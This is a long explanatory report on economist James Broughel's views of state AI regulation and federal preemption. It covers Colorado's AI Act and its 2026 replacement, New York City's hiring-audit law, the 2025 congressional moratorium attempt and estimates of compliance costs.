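# James Broughel on state AI laws and federal preemption

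## Who James Broughel is, and how state and federal AI law interact

James Broughel is an American economist who studies regulation, particularly its effects on economic growth. He has warned that if each state writes its own rules for artificial intelligence, companies will face a costly patchwork of differing rules that they must follow at the same time. Critics of a patchwork usually propose federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Members of Congress have put forward several versions since 2025, but as of December 2026 none that would preempt state AI laws in general has passed.

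Broughel earned his doctorate in economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He was an adjunct professor at the university's law school and a senior research fellow at its Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *James Broughel*. He then became a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, and held that post when he wrote "Rules for Robots", his framework paper on AI governance. He appears to have left since. CEI still listed him as a senior fellow in January 2026, but by November its profile page, *James Broughel*, described the post in the past tense and named no new employer. The page does mention a visiting fellowship at the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He studies how state environmental permitting affects small firms there, according to CEI's *CEI Scholar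 Selected for Hoover Institution Initiative on Policies Impacting Small Business*.

AI is a small part of Broughel's work. He wrote the book *Regulation and Economic Growth*, and his Forbes column covers topics such as energy and cryptocurrency. His main theme is what economists call regulatory accumulation. In work that the John Locke Foundation has partly republished, he points out that federal, state and local rules affect almost everything Americans do, from food labels to the flow of water in the shower, and that the number of rules has grown steadily. The worry is that officials judge each new rule separately, even though a business has to obey all of them.

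The argument that this slows growth, and doesn't just cost money once, depends on the opportunity cost of capital, which is the return that money would have earned in its next best use. RePEc's *James Broughel*, a list of his research, includes a 2021 working paper on this idea. The loss grows like compound interest, so a firm that spends C on paperwork today gives up C(1 + r)^t after t years, where r is the yearly return on investment. At 7 percent, a rate that federal agencies long used in their own analyses, a million dollars of compliance cost (what a firm spends to learn, follow and document a legal rule) means about two million dollars of lost capital after ten years and over seven and a half million after thirty.

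The same arithmetic applies to the benefits, because a person who avoids a loss thanks to a rule can invest that money too. The argument is therefore a reason to measure costs carefully and over a long period, but it does not establish in advance that a particular rule is bad. Broughel does not claim that it does, and in *Rules for Robots* he accepts that regulation will be necessary "where current law is inadequate and substantial market failures are present". He objects to governments writing rules before anyone has shown that there is a problem to solve.

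He has also spent years comparing states. At CEI he published studies of environmental permitting that presented North Dakota as a success and reform in Michigan as largely stalled. Such comparisons depend on states being free to set different policies, and a broad federal ban on state AI rules would take away some of that freedom.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, shows what a state can require of companies and how hard it can be to keep such a law in force. It was the first American law to regulate high-risk AI comprehensively, as Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) explain in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*. It covered any AI system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person, including decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and schooling.

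Suppose a bank buys a program that scores loan applicants. The software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) sets out the duties each would have had under Colorado's original AI law. Both had a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful discrimination that results from the use of an AI system. The developer had to give the bank documents on the known or foreseeable risks of this discrimination and a summary of how it had governed its data. The bank had to keep a written risk management policy, complete an impact assessment before using the program and, in some cases, review its performance every year. It also had to tell applicants beforehand that an AI system would play a part in the decision, and explain the decision afterwards. Only the state attorney general could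 enforce the law.

No company ever had to do any of this. Governor Jared Polis signed the act reluctantly, as Langehennig recounts in *Colorado is pumping the brakes on first-of-its-kind AI regulation*, and within about a year was supporting a federal pause on state AI laws. The act was due to start on February 1, 2026. Polis called a special session in August 2025 to rewrite it before then, but legislators could agree only on a delay to June 30, and a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts kept negotiating. Meanwhile, the AI company xAI sued to stop the act on constitutional grounds, and in April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily barred enforcement on April 27. The court did not decide whether the act was constitutional. Arnold & Porter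 explains that enforcement stopped because a replacement was probably coming.

Sponsors introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It repeals the 2024 provisions and replaces them with lighter duties, starting on January 1, 2027.

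The new law drops the term "high-risk" and covers automated decision-making technology, which it defines as anything that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, that helps to decide something about an individual. That definition is broader than AI, but the duties apply only where the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), this means the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the result. The bill also exempts many ordinary tools, including calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters.

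The bank's obligations are now mostly to disclose information. It must post a clear notice that it uses the technology. If it turns down an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the program's role in plain language, and to explain how the applicant can request more information, including the program's name and the sources of the personal data. The applicant can have wrong data corrected and can ask for a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a person with the authority to overrule the program. The software company must supply instructions, known limitations and a description of its training data. Both must keep records for three years. A lender whose notices under federal credit law already meet these requirements does not have to send a second notice.

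Colorado no longer requires a risk management policy, an impact assessment or an annual review, and it has dropped the special duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It now relies on its existing Anti-Discrimination Act to address such discrimination. That act is a generally applicable law, meaning it covers conduct whether or not anyone uses AI.

As of December 2026, the 2024 act has been repealed and its successor is law, but companies do not yet have to comply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, was still treating January 1 as the starting date on November 20. When Polis signed the bill, Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit might delay it. The attorney general did not publish interim draft rules until October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, about two months before the deadline. Writing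 for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw also objected that the state had not published a dollar estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. That complaint is fair, but critics who oppose state laws because of compliance costs need such figures too.

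Colorado's law also provides a small, real example of a patchwork. It applies to any person "doing business in Colorado", wherever its head office is. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day and generally require businesses to let consumers opt out of the technology, which Colorado's law does not. But a business does not have to offer the opt-out in California if it lets consumers appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. A company covered by both states' rules could therefore design one human appeal process for both. It would still have to check that process and its consumer notices against two sets of rules, which is more work than checking them against one, though the overlap should limit the extra cost.

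### Vetoed bills and the number of state bills

Many state AI bills never get as far as Colorado's. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) summarises California's SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic harm from the most advanced models and would have imposed risk assessments and new oversight on their developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, later introduced SB 53, which The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* describes as an attempt to bring transparency to the industry.

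Virginia's HB 2094 was much closer to the Colorado model and would have imposed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, calling it "burdensome" to the industry.

These outcomes affect how to read the statistic that supporters of preemption quote most. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told Congress in September 2025 that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, almost 50 of them in California. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, he offered the total as proof that the danger of a patchwork was real. But the total counts proposals, which companies don't have to comply with. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks bills on the legislatures' behalf, found in July 2025 that 38 states had adopted or enacted around 100 AI measures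 that year, about a tenth of Thierer's total. Some of those measures don't burden business, such as resolutions, rules for the government's own use of AI and a Montana law that protects a "right to compute" against regulation. The count also predates SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is based on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution and the federal laws that conform to it "the supreme Law of the Land". When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, judges must apply the federal one.

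The federal law has to be valid, however, and Congress can legislate only under a power that the Constitution gives it. For AI the obvious one is the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has read this to cover the channels and instruments of interstate trade and also economic activity that substantially affects it. A commercial AI model that a company trains in one state, runs from data centers in several others and sells in all fifty fits easily. (Courts also use the clause to limit state laws where Congress has done nothing, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause.)

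In express preemption, Congress states which state laws it means to displace, in a clause forbidding states to make or enforce them. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 was of this type, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. Disputes over a clause like this are mostly about its wording, such as what counts as AI and which state laws fall under an exception.

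Under field preemption, courts infer, even without an explicit statement from Congress, that it has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. Nuclear safety is the standard example, and it shows how much the outcome depends on where courts draw the field's boundary. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, but it let California block new plants because the state's reasons were economic. With no comprehensive federal AI statute in force, it is hard to see what field a court could find occupied.

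Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), interference with federal goals was enough. Federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, so an injured driver could not use state law to hold Honda liable for choosing something other than an airbag.

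The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has tried out an argument of this kind against Colorado. Section 5 of its founding statute forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter, the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that Colorado's liability rules press developers to alter their models' outputs, possibly in ways that mislead consumers and so violate Section 5. If that were right, federal law might preempt even the lighter act of 2026. But the statement was only a proposal, and a court would have to agree that the pressure exists and that it conflicts with federal law. Unless Congress has spoken plainly, courts also tend to presume that it did not intend to override the states in areas they have traditionally policed, such as consumer protection.

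A president's executive order can direct federal agencies to sue states or write rules within their existing powers, but it is not a statute and does not by itself cancel a state law.

One way Congress can act is to set a federal standard. A floor lets states demand more, so only a ceiling, which does not, would replace the patchwork of state laws with a single set of duties for companies. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, takes the federal-standard approach. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes it as a nationwide regulatory framework and the latest attempt at preemption.

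Congress can instead impose a moratorium, which bans states from enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years, without writing any duties of its own. The Institute for Law & AI judged that the proposal the Senate rejected in 2025 would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing". A moratorium also raises a legal problem that a federal standard mostly avoids. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order states to refrain from legislating, and that a preemption clause must apply to private parties by giving them duties or rights. Supporters of a moratorium can answer that it gives companies a right to build and sell AI free of state rules. The Court accepted a similar argument about a law that freed airline fares and routes from state control, but airlines remained under some federal regulation.

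Under a federal ceiling, the bank in Denver would follow whatever Congress had written about automated lending. Under a moratorium, it could stop sending Colorado's notices and offering Colorado's human review, and no new federal duty would replace them, though it would still have to obey the federal credit laws. If the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, as later drafts of the 2025 proposal did, a rejected applicant could probably still sue under Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act, but might never learn that a program had scored the application.

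## Broughel's first warning about state AI rules

Broughel's earliest known warning about a patchwork of state AI rules is in "Rules for Robots", which he probably finished in the autumn of 2023. He treats the events of July 2023 as recent and cites a *Time* article from September 13, but does not mention the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, which he later attacked in his Forbes column. Most of the paper is about federal and international proposals, such as a new AI agency or licences for advanced models. The warning about states takes up one paragraph near the end.

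In that paragraph Broughel writes that state and local governments are "rushing to regulate AI". His first example is a New York City law that requires companies using AI hiring software to tell job seekers in advance and to have independent auditors test the software every year for bias by race, ethnicity and gender. The law took effect on July 5, 2023 and covers applicants and employees who live in the city, but he thinks it "could end up influencing practices outside of New York". His second example, which gets a single sentence, is a proposal for AI safety legislation in California, an early outline of what became SB 1047. He concludes that without federal action the result could be "a patchwork of regulation across the various states".

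He then says that the costs of the New York law, like those of the European Union's draft AI Act, "could well end up being substantial", but he gives no figure for either. The only provision he singles out as possibly unworkable is a European duty to summarise the copyrighted material used in training. So in 2023 he was predicting a patchwork, and his evidence was one city's law and one bill that had not passed.

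His two worries about New York, that its law will change hiring elsewhere and that a patchwork of rules will be costly, are also in tension. If the city's law changes hiring elsewhere, that is probably because national employers find it easier to use one process everywhere. Those employers would then be following one rule, although job applicants in Ohio would be subject to a policy that New York's city council chose. A patchwork becomes costly when rules differ so much that no single process satisfies them all, or when following the strictest rule everywhere is too expensive.

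Broughel did not ask Congress to displace or pause state AI laws. In his conclusions, he places the burden of proof on "those advocating for preemptive regulation", which the later debate makes easy to misread as a reference to federal preemption of state law. He means rules written before anyone has shown harm, which Congress can write as easily as a state can.

### The four-step test

The paper's main contribution is a procedure for judging proposed rules. Broughel bases it on two documents that guide federal agencies: Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, and the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for analysing regulations. He wants legislators to follow the same principles. He doesn't discuss state legislatures specifically, but nothing in the procedure prevents them from using it.

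Regulators should first show that a problem exists. This usually means a market failure, in which a need goes unmet even though someone could meet it at an acceptable price, for instance because buyers lack information. Regulators should show that the failure is severe or systemic and explain its cause with evidence. A few isolated examples are not enough, "especially at the federal level". Broughel doesn't elaborate, but this suggests that a federal rule needs stronger evidence than a local one, which makes sense because a federal mistake affects the whole country.

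Broughel insists on finding the cause because treating a symptom can leave the problem in place. Suppose a facial recognition system often misidentifies people of one race because its training data included too few of them. Paying staff to correct each error would leave the system as biased as before, but better data might fix it. Sometimes an existing regulation is the cause, and the remedy may be to repeal it.

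The second step is to define the desired outcome in measurable terms. Regulators should choose the data in advance and set milestones, so that they and the public can tell whether the rule is working.

Step three is to list alternatives, beginning with no action, which is also the baseline for measuring costs and benefits. The other options include removing old rules, industry self-regulation, voluntary standards and enforcement of existing law. Broughel would turn to new regulation only after exploring these, and would start with the kinds that leave companies the most freedom. For self-driving cars, he would rather require a certain accuracy in recognising pedestrians than a particular sensor. He is most sceptical of licensing, which he expects to protect large incumbents and hurt small firms and open-source developers. He argues that anyone proposing a licensing scheme should, among other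 things, make it easy to repeal, for example with a clause that ends it unless there is strong evidence that it works.

He also notes that a rule can vary by region or firm size so that it isn't "one-size-fits-all". Differences between state laws can serve the same purpose when local conditions differ, but he doesn't make that connection. This argument for state variation is weaker for software that companies sell unchanged nationwide.

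The fourth step is to rank the alternatives, and Broughel recommends three methods. Cost-benefit analysis converts all of a rule's effects into dollars and subtracts the costs from the benefits. Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the goal as given and compares what each option costs per unit of success, such as each case of fraud prevented. Risk-risk analysis compares the risks a rule reduces with the risks it creates. Broughel gives the example of a costly regulation that harms people's health by raising energy prices.

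The methods can give different results. In a hypothetical example, one rule against biased hiring software requires audits, another requires only a notice to applicants, and preventing one unlawful rejection is worth $30,000.

| | Audit rule | Notice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $2 million |
| Unlawful rejections prevented | 500 | 200 |
| Benefit minus cost | $5 million | $4 million |
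| Cost per rejection prevented | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| New unlawful rejections caused | 350 | 0 |
| Net rejections prevented | 150 | 200 |

Based on the first four rows, cost-benefit analysis favours the audit rule and cost-effectiveness analysis favours the notice rule. The last two rows add a side effect: some employers drop the software to avoid the audits and return to human recruiters, who also discriminate. Risk-risk analysis then favours the notice rule. A complete cost-benefit analysis would also have counted the side effect, which would have put the audit rule $5.5 million behind. In practice, the result depends heavily on which effects the analyst remembers to include.

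Broughel makes an exception for threats to human survival. He thinks cost-benefit analysis can mislead in these cases, because almost any cost can seem justified by a small chance of saving humanity, and that it makes more sense to compare the cost-effectiveness of different precautions. He still wants evidence that the danger is real and that the remedy would work, but he accepts strict precautions where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he would allow legal limits on software likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. A narrow state law against that kind of catastrophe could therefore pass his test, although that leaves open whether a state or Congress should write it.

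### New York City's hiring law under the test

Broughel does not apply his four steps to the New York law. The attempt below is this report's own and uses evidence that appeared after he wrote.

The city passed the law, Local Law 144, in 2021. Besides the audit and the notice, employers must let applicants request an alternative process, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress*. But the city's rules don't require employers to grant the request.

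The audit consists mostly of calculating an impact ratio for each group. The auditor divides the share of the group's applicants whom the software selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If it selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. Federal guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software.

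When the city acted, the best-known case of biased hiring software was Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and which the company abandoned before Reuters reported on it in 2018. Broughel's standard rules out relying on isolated examples like this one. Stronger evidence came later. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had language models match résumés to job descriptions and found that the models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests. They tested models in a laboratory, not the products that New York employers were using, so the result makes a widespread problem plausible but doesn't show how common it was. There is also a reasonable theory of market failure, since applicants rarely know that software rejected them and an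 employer that buys a program may not know how it treats different groups.

The law does worse on the second step. It sets no target for reducing discrimination. Employers post their audits on their own websites instead of filing them with the city, so there is no central record for measuring progress.

That is why Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, needed 155 student investigators to find out what employers were doing. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, under 5 percent, and notices about the software from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because the city's rules cover software only if it replaces human judgment or weighs heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that uses no such software from one that uses it and ignores the law.

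In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's auditors found that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The city had several alternatives for the third step. Federal and city law already banned discrimination in hiring, whether or not an employer used software, so the city could have focused on investigating employers under those laws. It could also have required notices without audits, or set a minimum impact ratio, which would be closer to the performance standards Broughel likes. He generally favours disclosure over direct control but warns that it becomes burdensome when companies must undergo intrusive audits, and New York chose a form of disclosure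 that depends on an audit.

The fourth step can't be completed properly because all three ranking methods require an estimate of how many unlawful rejections the law prevented. Neither investigation measured that, or the law's total cost to employers. Few audits were published. If few employers commissioned them, the law can't have helped many applicants through audits, but it also can't have imposed the substantial costs that Broughel expected, at least not across most of the market. The employers who did comply may have borne a real cost while competitors did nothing.

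On this evidence, the law as the city wrote and enforced it fails the test, mainly because no one can show that it reduced discrimination. A version with a clearer scope, a public register of audits and active enforcement might do better, but it would also cost more, so the weak results so far don't show that a stricter law would be worthwhile.

### Waiting for evidence while states act

Broughel thinks agencies can already deal with many AI problems under existing law, and he suggests a "wait and see approach" instead of a federal AI commission. He wants Congress to get legislation right even if that takes longer. But he also expects a patchwork of state rules if the federal government fails to act. Federal delay therefore allows that patchwork to form unless the states wait too.

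In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Broughel called it "the biggest policy mistake of my lifetime" in Forbes, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Not Science Fiction and Can Wreck Our Lives*. A Forbes column that CEI republished, *Biden's New AI Executive Order Is Regulation Run Amok*, objected on legal grounds that the order used a 1950 law about wartime production to make companies hand over proprietary data. This criticism is consistent with his fear of a patchwork, because the order added federal duties without removing any state ones. But it shows that he didn't want just any federal action, and "Rules for Robots" doesn't specify what kind would help.

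No other writing by Broughel on state AI bills from before May 2025 is known, though he may have addressed the question elsewhere. The Competitive Enterprise Institute lists nothing by him on state AI laws, but its list is a selection and includes few of his Forbes columns.

Congress could resolve the tension by blocking state rules without writing any of its own. Erwin (2024) proposed this in the *Washington Times*, using as a model the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access. Congress could still pass narrow laws as particular problems arose, such as one on AI and copyrighted material. This would let it wait without a patchwork of state laws developing. The comparison with taxes is limited, though, because states can raise lost revenue in other ways but may be unable to protect people from an AI harm that no federal law covers if they can't regulate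 it themselves.

Blocking state laws is also a federal intervention, and by Broughel's own reasoning its supporters should have to justify it. They would need to show that differing state rules are already imposing serious, widespread costs, say what improvement they expect, and compare a ban with milder options such as model laws that states could choose to adopt. In 2023, one city's hiring law and a California proposal would not have been enough evidence to meet that standard.

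The other way is to let states go first and learn from the results. Broughel complains that policymakers have very little information about AI regulation and calls for rigorous research, and state and local laws can supply some of the evidence. New York's experiment showed how easily employers can avoid a rule that lets them decide whether it applies to them. One of Broughel's studies of state permitting is titled *Laboratories of Bureaucracy*, a play on the old description of the states as laboratories of democracy. The drawback is that companies also pay for the experiments that fail, and states don't always repeal those laws.

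## The 2025 proposal to halt state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans tried to halt state AI laws for ten years by adding a moratorium to H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that President Donald Trump named the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium stayed in the bill for about seven weeks. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* that it surprised people who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments.

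### From the House text to the Senate vote

The House text barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any existing or future law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. An automated decision system meant roughly any software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation that influences a human decision, so the ban reached well beyond chatbots. Goodman (2025) argued in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* that even people who like the idea of federal preemption should reject it.

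Under the proposal, states could still enforce laws that removed obstacles to AI or sped up permits for it. They could also enforce general laws, such as those on consumer fraud, if these treated AI the same as other systems that do a comparable job. Shortly before the vote, the House added an exception for laws that carry criminal penalties.

Supporters and critics disagreed about how much state law the ban would leave in place. The R Street Institute described the ban as covering laws that specifically target AI. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, reviewed existing state laws in five areas, including children's online safety and government use of AI, and warned that the ban's wording was broad enough to threaten many of them.

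The House passed the bill, including the ten-year ban, on May 22, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. In the Senate, the ban ran into a procedural problem. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Under reconciliation, senators can challenge any provision that doesn't affect the federal budget or affects it only incidentally. The ban was open to such a challenge because stopping states from enforcing their laws does not by itself raise or spend any money.

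Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving federal funds. Under his first version, a state that didn't comply could lose its share of a $42 billion broadband programme. He then narrowed the condition to $500 million in new money, but people still disagreed over whether the wording also endangered the larger fund, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*. The Senate text called the ban a "temporary pause" but kept its length at ten years.

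This change mattered more than the new name because a state could now keep its AI laws by giving up the money. If the condition covered only the $500 million, the average state stood to lose $10 million, an amount California could easily afford. The states whose laws most worried the proposal's supporters would then have had little reason to comply, and the patchwork of state laws would have remained. If the condition covered the whole programme, California would have risked almost $2 billion, and refusing would have been much harder.

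Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee decided the outcome. Her state had passed a law in 2024 that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she feared that the moratorium would block it. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She withdrew her support the next day and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, during what the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* describes as a 27-hour run of votes on amendments. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

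Alvarez (2025) points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that this margin does not mean nearly every senator opposes a ban on state AI laws. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision once the compromise had collapsed. Republicans wanted to finish a very large bill by July 4, and few had a reason to go on record for a clause that was certain to lose. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the decision "a clear rejection" of a decade-long moratorium. The vote did end this version, but it is weak evidence of how many senators would accept a shorter pause or a federal standard.

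### Supporters and opponents

Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines. In May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate in late June to remove it. *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a page from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, cites both groups. State officials had an interest in keeping their own powers, but the governors were opposing part of a bill that their party's president badly wanted. Some conservatives were more worried about children than about states' rights. Tutor (2025) argued in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* that the ban would paralyse state efforts against harms such as sexual deepfakes of minors.

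Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, endorsed the moratorium. When he signed his state's AI Act in 2024, he had called for "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would preempt differing state burdens, in a statement quoted in the R Street Institute's *Don't let the states derail America's AI revolution*. AI companies also disagreed with each other. In the *New York Times*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed a ten-year ban and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

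No statement by Broughel about the moratorium from May to July 2025 is known, though he may have discussed it in his Forbes column. He is now listed as a senior research adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Neither his move there nor the views of his previous employer, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, show what he thought of the bill. Later in 2025, Alex Reinauer and Jessica Melugin wrote in that institute's *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* that preemption was "likely the single best thing Congress could do" for AI. They wrote on the institute's behalf, and the document includes a disclaimer that it does not represent any individual employee.

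Other economists and policy analysts also argued for the proposal that year, saying mainly that differing state laws would cost too much and that one big state could end up setting rules for everyone.

### How much would compliance cost?

On the day of the vote, Daniel Castro called the result "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI" in *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025). Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which published the piece. ITIF is a think tank whose funders include technology companies. He feared that American companies would have to spend money complying with conflicting state rules while China followed a national strategy.

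Dollar figures for that spending are scarce. *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation* (Stout, 2025) opens its section on quantifying the costs of fragmentation with the familiar count of more than 1,000 state bills. In a June 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Joshua Levine used existing research on regulation and innovation to argue that state AI rules have high opportunity costs. His argument is close to Broughel's concern about lost growth, but evidence about regulation in general can't show what a particular AI law costs.

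Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose corporate partners have included Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated that complying with HB 2094, the Virginia bill that Governor Youngkin vetoed, would cost nearly $30 million. The total depends on how many firms the law covers and how much each one has to do. Divided among 300 firms, it comes to $100,000 each, which could be a serious burden for a start-up, while among 3,000 firms it comes to $10,000 each. Because of the veto, nobody could compare the estimate with what companies actually spent. The state would also have had costs, including at least three new enforcement officers, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*.

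The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, published a much higher estimate in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*. The paper examined AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions with definitions so broad that the state's water board thought they might cover Excel workbooks. AEI asked four language models what compliance would cost. Their estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, and from billions to low trillions of dollars for the whole economy. AEI acknowledges the wide ranges and says that its economy-wide totals include more companies than the law would probably cover. The estimates are also not independent, because the models learned from much of the same published material. The paper shows good reason to worry about loose definitions, but its method is a weak basis for any particular dollar figure.

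State privacy laws offer better evidence because companies have had to follow them for several years. TechFreedom's *Public Comment on Privacy Working Group Request for Information* (2025) treats state privacy and AI laws as one problem and calls for a federal privacy law that would also displace state rules on automated decisions. In 2019, consultants working for California's Department of Justice estimated that companies would initially spend up to $55 billion to comply with the state's new privacy law. They put the initial cost at about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That is $5,000 per employee for a firm of ten people and $40 per employee for a firm of 50,000. These were also forecasts, but the consultants were not working for the companies that would have to pay.

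Castro and two colleagues at ITIF estimated in 2022 that fifty different state privacy laws would cost businesses outside the states that passed them more than $1 trillion over ten years. By 2025 only about twenty states had broad privacy laws, and most of those outside California followed a similar template. The actual cost to out-of-state businesses has therefore probably been far lower than the estimate, although nobody seems to have measured it.

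The cost of complying with state AI rules depends as much on how much the rules have in common as on how many states adopt them. Suppose 20 states have AI rules, complying with one state's rules costs a company $100,000, and 80 percent of that work carries over to each of the other states. Each of the other 19 states then adds only $20,000, for a total of $480,000. In general, if complying with one state's rules costs c, n states have rules, and a share s of the work carries over, the total cost is c × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − s)].

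| | 80% overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying in 20 states | $480,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Share of revenue, $2 million firm | 24% | 100% |
| Share of revenue, $20 billion firm | 0.0024% | 0.01% |

Either total would barely affect the large firm, but the small one would probably have to leave some states or close. The patchwork argument is therefore much more convincing for start-ups than for the companies that dominate AI. For the same reason, a rule that large companies can easily comply with may protect them from competition.

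The example is close to a worst case for a small firm, though. A company with $2 million in revenue may not have customers in 20 states, and legislators can exempt it. Colorado's original act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some duties, and the heaviest obligations in California's SB 53 apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Small businesses can also gain from state rules. Brookings warned that a moratorium could disadvantage consumers and small and mid-sized firms.

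If Congress replaced the 20 laws in the example with one federal standard identical to the first state's law, the company would still spend $100,000 and would save $380,000. A moratorium would save it the full $480,000, but the additional $100,000 is the cost of having any rule at all, so saving it would also remove whatever protection the rule gave. Someone who objects only to duplication therefore has a reason to prefer the federal standard.

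Critics replied that large AI companies can afford to comply. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have long coped with differing state rules, and that AI companies already follow European rules stricter than anything an American state has passed. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, knew of no case where a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. This weakens the claim that the laws conflict, though complying with two compatible laws can still require two sets of paperwork.

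Later legislation suggests that the overlap can be large. By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most advanced models, and all three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer could therefore reuse much of its compliance work across the three states.

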